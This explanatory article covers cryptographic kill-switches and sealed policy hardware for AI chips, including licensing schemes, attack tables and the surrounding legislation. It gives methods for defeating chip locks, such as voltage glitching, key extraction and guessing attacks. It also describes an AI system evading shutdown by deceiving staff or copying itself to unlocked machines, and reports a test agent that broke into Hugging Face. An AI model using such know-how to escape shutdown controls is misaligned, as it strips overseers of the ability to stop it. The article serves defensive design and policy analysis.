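# How cryptographic kill-switches and sealed ethics hardware fail

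## What these mechanisms are and the two ways they can fail

A cryptographic kill-switch is a mechanism that stops a machine, or prevents it from running, based on a message that only the holder of a secret number can produce. Phones that stay locked after a theft and satellite-television cards that stop working when a subscription lapses use the same idea. Researchers and legislators now propose it for the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so that an authorised party could halt a smuggled chip or one running a dangerous system. Sealed ethics hardware is a protected component that holds a set of rules and blocks any action that breaks them. It is designed so that the AI system under those rules cannot change them.

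Whoever controls a computer can edit an off-switch made of ordinary software. Cryptography limits who can produce a valid command, and protected hardware limits who can tamper with the circuit that checks it. Both limits have to hold, because an owner who can bypass the circuit can avoid even a flawless signature check, and a thief with the right key can send commands that even a tamper-proof circuit will accept.

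### The parts

The basic tool is the digital signature. An authority, such as a chipmaker or a government office, generates two matching numbers, a signing key *sk* and a public key *pk*. It keeps the signing key secret and gives out the public key. To sign a message *m*, the authority computes a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key can compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which is true only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. For properly implemented schemes in common use, nobody has published a practical way to compute the signing key from the public key on existing computers.

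A chip can therefore store the public key without keeping it secret, and a thief who reads it still can't sign permissions. But if a thief replaced it with their own key, the chip would accept permissions the thief had signed, so manufacturers burn the key, or a fingerprint of it, into memory that nobody can rewrite.

A signature shows who approved a message but not when, so an eavesdropper could record a valid permission and send it again later. To prevent this, the chip picks a new random number for each request, called a nonce (a number used once), and accepts only an answer that contains it. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a recorded answer will in practice never match a later request unless the random-number generator is faulty.

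Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device that controls its hardware. Makers sometimes need to repair it, so they leave it rewritable and have the chip check their signature on each version before running it. Earlier code performs that check, and something earlier still must check that code. The chain ends at the root of trust, the hardware and first code on which every later security check relies. Nothing inside the chip checks it. Manufacturers usually build its first code permanently into the silicon, so a mistake there tends to last as long as the chip does.

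The authority also has to judge a machine it cannot see, so it relies on attestation, a signed statement by the device about its identity and the software it runs. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware and signs it with its own device key, which is separate from the authority's signing key. A related mechanism is the trusted execution environment, a processor area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator. On an ordinary server, the operator can read and change anything in memory, including a permission check meant to restrain the operator.

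### One licence, from request to expiry

A locked chip will not run without a licence, which is a signed, limited permission. Take an imaginary AI chip, number 4711, whose licences last seven days. At the factory, the maker stores the authority's public key and a unique device key in the chip, and sends the authority the public half of the device key. When the buyer switches the chip on, the root of trust checks the firmware's signature and starts the firmware. The chip has no valid licence in memory yet, so it generates a nonce *N*, stores it, and sends the authority a request containing its chip number, *N* and an attestation.

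The authority checks the attestation with the public half of the device key. If it is valid, the request came from chip 4711 and the chip is running approved firmware. The next decision is administrative and has little to do with cryptography. The authority checks whether anyone has reported the chip stolen and whether the registered owner still has the right to use it. If the records look satisfactory, the authority composes the licence *L* = (4711, *N*, 7 days), computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *L*) and sends both back.

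The chip then checks that the signature verifies under the stored public key, that the number in the licence is 4711, and that the nonce matches the stored nonce, *N*. If all three checks pass, the chip erases *N* so that the same licence cannot be used twice, and sets a counter to seven days. Either firmware or a security block can do this work. A security block is a small circuit that checks licences itself and controls one function the chip needs. The counter runs down while the chip operates. Each day the chip sends a new request with a new nonce, and a new licence resets the counter to seven days. If the authority stops answering or refuses the requests, the counter reaches zero and the chip loses a function it needs to work.

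Mathematics protects only part of this path. A signature is valid even if the authority's records were wrong when it signed. An owner who can slow the counter can make a seven-day licence last longer. A designer can avoid relying on a clock by counting completed calculations instead of seconds, but someone then has to decide how many calculations a week of legitimate work requires.

### Waiting for "off" and waiting for permission

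Chip 4711 has a deadman's switch, which stops the device unless permission keeps arriving. With the more familiar kind of kill-switch, the device runs until it receives a signed "off" command. The second design is attractive because honest users notice nothing when the network or the authority's server breaks down.

It also fails if the command never reaches the chip, and cryptography cannot prevent this. A signature guarantees only that a command is genuine. An owner can unplug the network cable, block the authority's address in a firewall or put the machine in a metal enclosure that keeps out radio signals, and the chip will go on running. These precautions are easy to take with AI chips because a training run can in principle proceed with no outside connection once the data are in the building.

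If the owner of a chip with a deadman's switch shields it in the same way, the chip can't reach the authority, so it uses up its last licence and halts. A smuggler must then obtain a valid licence or break the lock, and both are harder than pulling out a cable. But every honest owner also depends on a service that has to keep working for as long as the chips do.

### Sealed policy units

A kill-switch lets people outside the machine decide when to shut the whole machine down. A sealed policy unit is a protected component that holds fixed rules and checks each action the AI system proposes against them, without anyone outside taking part. It sits between the system and whatever the system acts through, such as a motor or a payment network, and passes on only the actions that comply. When it blocks an action, the rest of the machine keeps running.

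Suppose an AI system controls a hospital infusion pump, and a sealed rule caps the amount of a drug per hour. The unit that enforces the rule needs only one measurement and one comparison, and engineers can test it thoroughly. A rule against deceiving patients is harder to enforce because no sensor reading corresponds to deception. Somebody must first translate the rule into quantities that the unit can measure, and the unit then enforces that translation instead of the original rule. The seal also makes errors harder to correct. If nobody can change the rules, a mistake in them is permanent, but if the maker can change them with a signed update, so can anyone who steals the signing key.

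### Failure to stop and wrongful stop

All these mechanisms can fail in two ways. In a failure to stop, the device keeps running when it should have halted. In a wrongful stop, the device halts when it should have kept running, either by accident or because an attacker triggered the switch. A sealed policy unit can make the same errors on a smaller scale, by allowing a forbidden action or blocking a necessary one. The infusion pump above would block a necessary dose if a patient's unusual condition required more than the cap.

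Reducing one kind of failure often makes the other more likely. For example, a shorter licence limits how long a stolen chip can run, but also gives the authority less time to repair a broken server. If chips renew every day and each licence lasts *T* days, a chip stolen just after a renewal can run for up to *T* days, even if the authority learns of the theft at once and refuses all further requests. If the authority's server breaks down just before the next renewal, lawfully held chips have *T* − 1 days left, and they all stop if the outage lasts longer than that.

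| Licence length | Longest run of a stolen chip | Longest outage that honest chips survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 7 days | 7 days | 6 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 29 days |

The trade-off is not absolute. A second licence server in another city makes outages rarer without lengthening anyone's licence. But that server also needs a signing key, which gives thieves and corrupt employees another place to get one.

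The right value of *T* depends on what the chip does. If a chip in a research cluster is wrongly stopped for a day, the researchers would lose a day's work. If an ambulance service depends on the chip, the same stop could kill people, and a designer might reasonably accept a month of use by a thief to avoid it.

### Who might attack

A lock that stops one adversary may be useless against another, because adversaries differ in their goals and in what they can access.

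Thieves and smugglers both want the chip to run. Legislators mostly have smugglers in mind. *UNANIMOUS*, Congressman Bill Huizenga's press release on his chip-tracking bill, describes networks and front companies that move American chips into restricted countries. Smugglers may hold the hardware only briefly, and may prefer to resell it rather than attack it themselves.

A kill-switch is unusual in computer security because it protects an outsider's interest against the machine's owner. Whoever buys the machine becomes that owner, with physical access to it, as much time as an attack takes, and often hundreds of identical chips to practise on and ruin.

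An insider at the chipmaker or the licensing authority may not need to break anything. With access to the signing key, he can cause both kinds of failure, by licensing a smuggled chip or by sending a valid stop command to a competitor's data centre.

States can do what owners do, but with the resources of national laboratories. They can also use the law to compel the authority, so a foreign buyer may see another country's safety feature as a threat of wrongful stop. Chinese regulators made that complaint in the summer of 2025, when they summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and asserted that it had mature technology to track its chips and disable them remotely (Fortune, 2025). They cited unnamed American AI experts, which is weak evidence. Nvidia denied that its products had any such backdoor and added that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025).

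The last adversary is the AI system itself. It usually can't physically open the hardware's case, so it has to work through software, network connections and people it can deceive or persuade. It could look for a flaw in the firmware or steal an employee's password. It could also copy itself to machines that have no lock and keep running there even if the switch shuts down the original machine. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) makes it a reportable incident if an AI system, outside structured testing, interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down or conceals its actions from a shutdown mechanism.

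### What exists in December 2026

The mechanism closest to deployment on AI chips is location verification, which reports where a chip is but does not disable it. Newspapers and politicians easily confuse it with a kill-switch.

The most technical variety uses a ping, a short message sent to measure how long the reply takes. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs and returns. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message travels both ways, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds comes from at most 150*t* kilometres away. A ten-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and in practice nearer, because signals in optical fibre are about a third slower than light in a vacuum. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The bound fails if somebody extracts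 the device key and lets another computer near the server answer in the chip's place. If a smuggler disconnects the chip, the server gets no reply, but the chip keeps calculating. An authority could respond by refusing the next licence, but stopping the chip would then depend on the licence rather than the ping.

Nvidia already has a location tool called Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 to let customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centres. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that Nvidia had confirmed the tool could also show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI computing to use it. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software verifies which chips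 a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia says more than 100,000 data-centre processors are covered and promises to check customers' sites after delivery too. These figures and promises are the company's own, made in the week its chief executive was to answer questions in Congress about chips that had reached China.

The Chip Security Act would require this kind of tracking for exported chips. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who designed chips when he was a particle physicist, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. The scheme would be modest to administer. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department would need ten more full-time employees and $12 million up to 2031.

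Huizenga also offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), gives the fullest account of the plan. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require exported AI data-centre chips to have a mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them illegally. The mechanism could be a ping, a periodic inspection, or an "attestation" in the legal sense, which is a company's written assurance that all its chips are accounted for and involves no signature by any chip. The Secretary could also demand reports of tampering. After two years, the Secretary would have to estimate, among other things, what it would cost an adversary to defeat stronger mechanisms at scale.

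Under one clause in the amendment, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a device work only inside a permitted area). The law would therefore not require a kill-switch, but the clause does not ban one. It is open to dispute whether the Secretary could choose to require one later under the power to add stronger mechanisms.

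The bill is close to passing but has not yet passed. In July a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), reported that the Senate would attach it to its own defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package. Her unnamed sources said the text had changed little. Congress had not yet released or voted on the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Until the final text is released, the kill-switch clause in Huizenga's June amendment is only a guide to what the law will contain.

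Industry has disputed whether chip tracking can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the opposite, but that they never put it in writing. A sponsor's memory of a conversation is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers is better evidence that tracking can work, at least among customers who cooperate, though it shows little about whether tracking would work on smugglers.

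Foster wants to stop unlicensed chips from working as well as locate chips. Reuters described an earlier plan of his to track chips after sale and prevent unlicensed ones from booting up, but the Chip Security Act adopted only the tracking. He has now announced a separate bill for 2027. According to Infobae, it would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. That would be a full cryptographic kill-switch, much like the one in chip 4711. The bill has only been announced so far, and it is still unclear how long a licence would last, who would hold the signing key and what would happen to honest owners in an outage.

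The AI Kill Switch Act has the least to do with cryptography of the four, and its draft text doesn't mention keys or locks on chips. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to any company that offers others an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from answering, cut off its users and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take these steps, and it could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying the order.

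The drafters gave some thought to wrongful shutdowns. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and could provide for moving dependent services to a backup system or an older version of the model. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the Secretary had to rule on it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, said in Reason magazine's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the measure was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to end an emergency. His forecast is untested because no shutdown order has been issued under such a law.

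Failure to stop is a problem for the bill too. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was being tested at the time and used an unreleased OpenAI model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would have covered this case, since it excludes incidents in structured testing and covers companies through the systems they offer to others. An order to a company also wouldn't stop a stolen copy of its model running on someone else's computers. On 26 November the bill, now H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu was hoping for a vote before the Congress ends in January.

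## Design studies of off-switches for AI chips

Foster wants the law to require processors that refuse to run without a licence, but so far these exist only on paper and in simulation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the published proposals in April and graded hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. The proposals still help show how off-switches could fail, because their designers list the attacks they expect. These lists are fairly good evidence, since designers have little reason to invent weaknesses. The proposed countermeasures deserve less trust because no attacker has yet had a chip to test them on.

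### Licensing by firmware update

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, looked for the quickest way to add a licence check to AI chips, including those customers already owned. Researchers call the scheme offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent connection. The chip's owner can fetch licences by any route, even email.

A licence in this design is a small signed file containing the chip's number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which last a little under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second. When the chip starts, its firmware makes the same checks as chip 4711 in the earlier example, except that it checks for a serial number higher than any it has used before instead of a matching nonce. It records that number and then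 counts down the cycles until the chip needs another licence.

The design depends on three hardware features. The chip must check the signature on its firmware. It must also have rollback protection, which keeps the owner from reinstalling an older version that has a genuine signature but no licence check. Finally, it needs memory that keeps its contents without power and can't be rewritten by the owner, to record which licences have been used. Petrie inferred from Nvidia's product brief that the H100, a widely used AI chip, has all three.

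He could not tell how much of that protected memory was free, and guessed at tens or hundreds of bits. With so little space, each licence would have to last longer. If a chip has 100 spare bits and uses one per licence, it can accept only 100 licences, so each must last about 18 days to cover a five-year life. A thief who takes the chip just after a renewal can use it for all 18 days.

Petrie found several other ways around the check. If the manufacturer signs and releases a version with a security hole, an owner who declines later updates can exploit the hole indefinitely. A regulator would therefore want each chip to attest that it has updated, but anyone who extracts the device key that signs the attestation can forge it. In 2025 researchers extracted keys of this kind from server processors in an attack they named TEE.fail. Owners could also stockpile licences while the regulator was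 still granting them.

Physical attack is the weakness Petrie admits most plainly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) later described the most common method. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Designers can make the chip repeat the check and compare the results. But an attacker who gets past it once has removed the whole lock, because the firmware they replaced was what counted the cycles.

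Petrie answered that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. He thought a chipmaker could deploy the system within a year. More than two years later, Nvidia is making a tool compulsory for some customers, but it reports on chips and doesn't license them.

### Thousands of security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tried to remove the single point of failure. He proposed spreading the licence check over thousands of security blocks, each with a small but essential job. One block might perform additions, and another might route data packets left or right depending on the first bit of the address. A block without a licence stops doing its job, and the chip's calculations come out wrong.

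Each block stores a number called the usage allowance, which follows four rules:

1. It starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
2. It rises by a set amount when the block receives a valid licence.
3. It falls by one with each operation the block carries out.
4. When it reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

To get a licence, a block generates a 128-bit nonce from electrical noise. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner passes them to the authority, which signs a licence for each nonce. Each block checks its licence's signature with a built-in public key, so it holds no secret for a spy to extract.

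Under the rule about powering on, even an honest owner needs new licences for every chip in the building after a power cut before the chips can work. A stock of spares would be useless because each licence works only for one particular nonce. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days in case the network connection breaks, but these keep chips working through a network outage only if the chips also stay switched on.

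The blocks would take up little of the chip. The signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates at four transistors each, or 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the whole block up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would then need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 is tight once designers add voltage-attack detectors and other protections that smartcards and payment terminals have needed. The objection is reasonable, since Petrie's estimate leaves only 4,000 transistors for everything except the signature check. But even if every block were three times as large, all 10,000 would use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

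Petrie's estimate of the risk that a nonce will repeat contains an error. He assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing licences twice a day for five years, and arrives at 36 trillion past licences, but those inputs give 3.65 trillion. The larger figure would fit the 10,000 blocks per chip that he uses elsewhere. With either figure, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁵ or less, so the error doesn't affect his conclusion.

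A faulty random-number generator is a more serious risk. If it produced only 40 unpredictable bits instead of 128, it could generate only about 1.1 trillion different nonces, fewer than the number of licences already issued. A smuggler with a large collection of old licences could expect to find some that worked. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block to guard against this.

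### The attacks Petrie expects

Petrie's main concern is a secret non-state project with expert engineers and a budget of around a billion dollars that wants to unlock chips in bulk (10,000 or more). He would also like the design to withstand a state that attacks openly, may have helped make the chips and may know unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. He also aims to prevent anyone from using the blocks to halt legitimate work, leak data or alter results.

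Besides ordinary logical flaws in the design, he considers ten kinds of attack, seven on the chip and three on the system around it.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Petrie's main countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Licence reuse | Sends an old licence again | A random nonce, or a counter in permanent memory |
| Execution bypass | Uses only the parts of the chip that no block controls | An audit of the layout, with several blocks on every path |
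| Glitching | Disturbs the voltage or fires a laser so that a check goes wrong | Thousands of separate blocks, random timing, glitch detectors |
| Physical tampering | Rewires circuits with a focused beam of ions | Very small features, security transistors placed beside essential ones, sealed enclosures |
| Secret extraction | Probes the chip or measures its power use and radio emissions | No stored secrets in the main design, a different secret for each block in others |
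| Supply-chain compromise | Hides a backdoor during design or manufacture | Audits of the design, dismantling and imaging a sample of chips |
| Broken cryptography | Forges licences, perhaps with a quantum computer | Several algorithms, and some blocks that use no cryptography |
| Key deletion | Destroys every copy of the authority's signing key | Encrypted backups in different places |
| Key theft | Signs unlimited licences | A quorum of key holders, different keys for different batches of chips |
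| Network disruption | Cuts the chips off from the authority | Licences that last for days, satellite links, couriers |

Redundancy helps most against physical tampering. If an attacker had to make one edit in each block and each edit took a minute, unlocking 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take 100 million edits, or about 190 years on one machine. The one-minute figure is hypothetical and favors the attacker because, as Petrie points out, current AI chips have features smaller than most editing tools can resolve. Ansari agrees that even a state laboratory could not economically edit thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari thinks a state would do better to insert a backdoor at the design stage or in the factory, which would affect a whole production run.

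The cost of physical attack may fall. Ion-beam machines and electron microscopes are getting cheaper, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop for specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The paper also mentions reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Moving components around a circuit board takes much less precision than editing a transistor, but the reports suggest that there is money for physical modification on an industrial scale when chips are scarce.

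Ansari also warns that well-funded private attackers can buy equipment that recovers keys from a chip's power consumption. This attack poses little threat to Petrie's main block, which only verifies signatures and so handles no secret, but it is a greater threat to the alternative blocks he proposes as insurance.

### One flaw in every block

Petrie argues that his design reverses the attacker's usual advantage in computer security. An attacker normally has to succeed only once, but here would have to get past every block without damaging the chip.

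A small model shows how far the argument goes. Let *n* be the number of blocks. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker can bypass a given block with the time and money available, and let *c* be the probability that the attacker finds a flaw common to all the blocks. If the blocks are otherwise independent, the probability of unlocking the whole chip is

P = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

The table below sets *c* at one in a thousand. All the probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p* or *c* for a real block.

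| Chance of bypassing one block | 1 block | 100 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 99% | 37% | 0.1% |

With 10,000 blocks, even an attacker who can beat 99 in every 100 has practically no chance of beating them all separately. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the flaw the blocks share, and adding more blocks does not reduce it. Once the chip has a few thousand blocks, an engineer with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on finding shared flaws.

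The blocks are copies of one circuit, so a logical error in one is present in all of them. They also accept the same authority's signature, so a thief with the signing key can license every block on every chip in the batch. And *p* is not really independent from block to block, because an attacker who has ruined a few hundred chips while learning to beat one block has also learned a lot about the other 9,999.

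The model also assumes that the attacker must defeat every block. Petrie says so in his introduction, but in describing the design he says that the attacker would have to disable the majority. An attacker with a 90% chance of defeating each block will almost never defeat all 10,000, but will almost always defeat more than half. How many the attacker must defeat depends on how much useful work the chip can do with some blocks halted. Petrie expects very little, since one broken part would corrupt the overall computation. But manufacturers already sell large chips with some faulty units switched off, so a designer would have to check that nobody could route work around the halted blocks in the same way.

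Petrie proposes mixing several designs on one chip so that an attacker who discovers a single flaw can't defeat them all. One variant avoids random numbers by making each nonce from the block's own number and a counter. It records each licence by permanently altering one bit of memory, and 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licences over five years. Writing those bits requires a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off. Another variant replaces signatures with a secret key shared between the block and the authority. This protects against a quantum computer that could forge signatures, but it puts a secret key on the chip, which the main design avoids.

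The last variant uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 random bits in the block and gives the authority a copy. Each licence must contain 50 of these bits, which the block selects at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper has seen at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret, and would typically have to guess 25 of the next 50. There are 2²⁵ combinations, and Petrie estimates that at one guess a second this would delay an attacker by about a year.

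That estimate is too high if the attacker can discard a request and ask for a new one, because some requests will consist mostly of bits the attacker knows. The attacker has a one-half chance of knowing each requested bit and guesses an unknown bit correctly half the time, so the chance of answering one bit correctly is three-quarters. The chance of answering all 50 correctly is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. At two seconds for each new request and guess, the average wait is about six weeks. Limiting the number of new requests would restore most of the protection, and the attacker would still have to deal with the other kinds of block.

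O'Gara and colleagues also suggest varying the design from chip to chip, so that a successful attack works on only a fraction of them. They add that data centres replace AI chips about every three years, which limits the time attackers have to use what they learn about one generation.

### When the blocks stop honest owners

Redundancy that hinders attackers also creates more ways to stop a chip by mistake. If any of a chip's *n* blocks can halt it, and each has probability *q* of doing so wrongly at some point in the chip's life, the probability of a wrongful stop is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one in a million, again as an illustration, and the chip has 10,000 blocks, that probability is just under 1%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, about 1,000 would stop wrongly. To reduce the rate to one chip in a million, *q* would have to be no more than one in ten billion.

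Combining several designs on one chip makes wrongful stops more likely. Suppose a chip carries five independently developed designs. Each has one chance in a thousand of containing a flaw that lets attackers through, and one in a thousand of containing a different flaw that halts honest chips. An attacker needs a usable flaw in all five, and the probability of that is 10⁻¹⁵. But an honest chip can be halted by a flaw in any one of them, which has a probability of about 0.5%, roughly five times that of a single design. Such a flaw could also appear in every chip of the model on the same day.

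Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but answers that chipmakers can control this risk with the methods they already apply to the many other ready-made circuits in a chip. He also calls for audits of the finished design and proposes dismantling a sample of chips, which would help to expose a hidden switch. His answer is fair for ordinary design errors, because engineers are good at testing the thousands of parts that have to work in a modern processor. It is weaker for errors that appear only after years of use, because the manufacturer can't update a circuit fixed in silicon.

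Petrie's design is even weaker against deliberate triggering. One of its countermeasures is a detector that resets a block's allowance when it senses a voltage attack. A saboteur could stop the chip by disturbing the voltage on purpose, and an unreliable power supply might do the same by accident.

A designer could make accidental stops rarer by giving the chip enough spare circuitry to keep working with one block halted. In the example above, a wrongful stop would then require two faulty blocks on the same chip, and the number of affected chips would fall from about 10,000 in a million to about 50. An attacker would still have to defeat 9,999 of the 10,000 blocks. Petrie doesn't propose this, and it wouldn't help with an error common to all the blocks. The chip could also tolerate only a few halted blocks, because one that could work with half its blocks halted would be much easier to unlock.

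### The Princeton prototype

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents a working circuit for a simpler kind of switch than the one in Ansari's review. The circuit is a module for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. A trusted monitor outside the chip decides when to intervene and sends the module a 64-byte message. The module uses a secret key stored on the chip to confirm that the message is genuine, and a replay counter to reject any message it has already accepted. It then disables the processor or slows it down. Software on the machine, including the AI system, has no interface to the module.

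Forzani wrote the module as a register-transfer description, which specifies what each storage element in a circuit holds after every clock tick, and added it to two small GPU designs. The module accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched states as intended. Checking a message took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at ordinary speeds. Forzani estimates that the module would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, that would be at most about 80,000 transistors, the size of two of Petrie's blocks.

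These results are good evidence that the logic needs few hardware resources and can be correct. But a register-transfer description doesn't model voltages, heat or manufacturing defects, so testing it can't show how the circuit would behave if somebody fired a laser at it or cut one of its wires. Two small designs also don't show whether engineers could fit the module into a data-centre chip without slowing the chip down. The monitor could also fail to detect the danger, in which case even a perfect switch would do nothing.

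The design also makes some choices that Petrie rejected. The chip runs until it receives a command to stop, which an owner can block. It stores a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could forge messages. If every chip had the same key, one extraction would be enough to stop them all. If each message switches the chip between running and stopped, a sender who doesn't know whether the last message arrived can't be sure whether the next will stop the chip or restart it.

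In a follow-up from the same university, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) try to make wrongful stops less damaging. They argue that a complete shutdown also halts harmless work on the chip and creates a single point of failure. They propose restricting the chip's access to its own memory instead, to slow it by degrees. In a detailed simulation of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, the strongest restrictions cut performance by up to 80%. The chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles.

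The effect depends on what the chip is doing. When a language model reads a prompt, shrinking the fast memory that the chip's cores share slows it greatly, but making that memory respond later has almost no effect. The reverse is true when the model writes its answer. An authority that applied only one restriction would therefore leave half the work running at nearly full speed. Even after an 80% cut in performance, five throttled chips can together do about as much as one unthrottled chip. Ma and colleagues also assume that no attacker can alter the hardware on the chip, even with physical possession of it. Petrie doesn't assume this, and much of his design exists for that reason.

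### Sealed enclosures and guarantee processors

Another group of proposals would protect the chip with a physical enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one that contains the AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor, a small separate computer that checks how the owner uses the chip. The guarantee processor can require a licence, as Petrie's blocks do. It can also apply rules to the work itself, such as a limit on the total computation in a training run, and in that role it is a sealed policy unit. Overseers named in advance could change the rules if enough of them agreed.

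In Ansari's comparison, Petrie's blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no common boundary to defend. An enclosure lets engineers concentrate their protections in one place, but the guarantee processor inside it becomes a single point of failure.

Petrie and Aarne suggest enclosing the chip in a mesh of fine wires, with sensors that detect any break. If the aim is only to catch cheating, the enclosure just has to show damage that an inspector can see, but to prevent unlicensed use it must permanently disable the chip before an intruder reaches the guarantee processor. The options they list for doing this include a burst of high voltage from a capacitor and a coating of nanothermite, which burns intensely when a small current ignites it.

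A false alarm that only paused a chip could interrupt a training run, but one that set off the nanothermite would also destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore make keeping false alarms rare one of their design goals, though they give no target rate. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate would cause trouble in a large cluster. If each chip raised one false alarm in a thousand years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 100 a year.

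Tamper sensors need electricity, so an attacker could wait for the battery to run down and then open the box. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggests a circuit that uses power to hold back the ignition, so that the chip destroys itself if the power runs out. This would stop an attacker from waiting out the battery, but a battery failure in a warehouse would also destroy a lawful owner's chip.

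Heat and maintenance cause further problems. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through a wall designed to keep tools out. Petrie and Aarne consider passing air through a metal foam that leaves no straight path to the chip. A larger box around a whole rack would be easier to cool and quicker to design, but the owner could not open it for repairs. If each of 72 chips in a rack had a 5% chance of failing in a year (an invented figure), there would be a 98% chance that at least one would fail. Petrie and Aarne propose sealing in spare chips.

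They also propose using several guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would check one another's results. This makes a hidden backdoor less useful, but they note in a footnote that it may increase the risk of sabotage through one compromised processor. A single dishonest processor can stop the chip if all of them have to agree before it runs, but not if there are three and the majority decides.

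Petrie and Aarne are cautious about the strength of the enclosure itself. They found four security devices on sale with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. None had been publicly broken, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. They nevertheless believe a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they could not estimate the cost per device. The cost matters because a state that can open one device for a million dollars is a much smaller threat than one that can open thousands cheaply.

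Work has fallen behind the schedule in the 2024 memo, which hoped for convincing prototypes of the complete system by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use, but in April 2026 Ansari still gave the full design the same grade as hardware off-switches. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version built into the chips would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips at the forefront of AI, from the day a manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started now, that would happen between 2030 and 2034, and until then owners could do advanced work on chips with no switch.

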